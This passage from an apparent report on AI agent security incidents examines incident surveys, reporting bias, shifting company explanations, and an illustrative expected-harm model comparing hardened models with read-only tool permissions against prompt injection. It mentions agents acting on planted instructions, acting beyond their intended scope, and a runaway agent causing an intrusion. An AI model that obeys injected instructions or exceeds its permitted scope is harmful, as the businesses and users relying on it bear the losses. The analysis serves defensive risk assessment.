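Surveys suggest that many more incidents go unpublished. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 501 American IT and security leaders in which 77% said an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57%, or about 286 people, had a confirmed case. By comparison, the public Orca AI Incident Archive had 354 agent security records from December 2024 to September 2026, of which 127 involved confirmed harm (TECH+, *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件*, 2026).

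The two figures measure different things. An agent that acts on a misleading email may do no harm, and the survey has no figures for losses. IRONSCALES, which commissioned the survey, sells email security. In another survey, by Enterprise Management Associates, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*), which can also be harmless.

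Public databases depend on what people choose to submit or publish. The AI Incident Database, one of Cyera's sources, takes voluntary submissions, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that this biases the sample. A separate list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, covers attackers who use AI. Of its 289 incidents, 201 each have only one independent publisher as a source, so nobody has checked most of them against a second account.

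Accounts of an incident, including its stated cause, can also change. Trend Micro first dated the start of the Vercel intrusion to around June 2024, about 20 months earlier than the date in its later version. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped WorkOS with companies that hackers had attacked. Two days later, WorkOS attributed the intrusion to the researcher's runaway agent. An analyst would have recorded an attacker on the first day but might not have by the end of the week.

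Companies involved in an incident often supply the explanation that others repeat. Salesloft hired the investigators who traced its breach, Amazon attributed its outage to a user, and Railway stressed that the right kind of token existed. These accounts may well be accurate, but each company had a reason to prefer causes that reflected less badly on its product.

### Comparing remedies by expected harm

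A simple formula helps to separate what the remedies do:

expected harm = exposure × chance of success × reachable damage

Exposure is how often a dangerous situation arises, such as an agent reading a planted instruction. The chance of success is the share of those situations that lead to a harmful action, and reachable damage is the average loss when they do. Hardening a model mainly lowers the chance of success, while narrower permissions mainly lower the reachable damage. The formula also applies to incidents without an attacker, such as PocketOS, where exposure would be how often an agent meets an obstacle while it has access to a powerful token.

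These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 10,000 shops run the same kind of assistant, and each assistant reads 20 planted instructions a year. One in 100 succeeds and costs the shop $1,000 on average. Each year there are 200,000 attempts and 2,000 successes, with an expected harm of $2 million.

Now suppose a new model cuts the chance of success by 90%, while a new SDK makes tools read-only and so cuts the average loss by 80%. If every shop upgrades, the model does better. But many shops may not upgrade:

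| Share of shops that upgrade | Yearly harm with the new model only | Yearly harm with the new SDK only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 60% | $920,000 | $1,040,000 |
| 30% | $1,460,000 | $1,520,000 |
| 10% | $1,820,000 | $1,840,000 |

Unless nearly every shop upgrades, the number of shops that adopt a remedy matters much more than which remedy they adopt. If 30% take the new model but 60% take the new SDK, the SDK prevents more incidents than the model, even though it is the weaker remedy in each shop.

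Using both remedies helps, but how much depends on which shops upgrade. With 30% of shops still upgrading the model and 60% upgrading the SDK, the expected harm falls to about $760,000 if shops make the two decisions independently. If every shop that upgrades the model also upgrades the SDK, the harm falls only to $932,000, of which $800,000 comes from the 40% of shops that upgrade nothing. This second case seems more realistic, because a builder who keeps one component up to date probably looks after the others.

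A change on a provider's own servers avoids this problem. Suppose a delay like Railway's only halved the average loss, but reached all 10,000 shops at once. The harm would be $1 million. The new model would reduce harm further only if more than about 56% of shops adopted it, and the new SDK only if more than 62.5% did.

Real upgrade rates are hard to guess. Model companies eventually switch off old models, which forces builders to switch, though some will choose a cheaper and less resistant model. An SDK can stay in a product for years, and a new default may not affect tools that a builder has already configured.

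The three factors can also affect each other. If attackers respond to the hardened model by trying ten times as often, they cancel the 90% gain in the invented example. They could do the same against the read-only tools, but each success would still do only a fifth as much damage as before. Builders may also respond to a better model by giving it more access. If a shop upgrades its model and then gives the assistant a refund tool, each attack is less likely to succeed but can do more damage.
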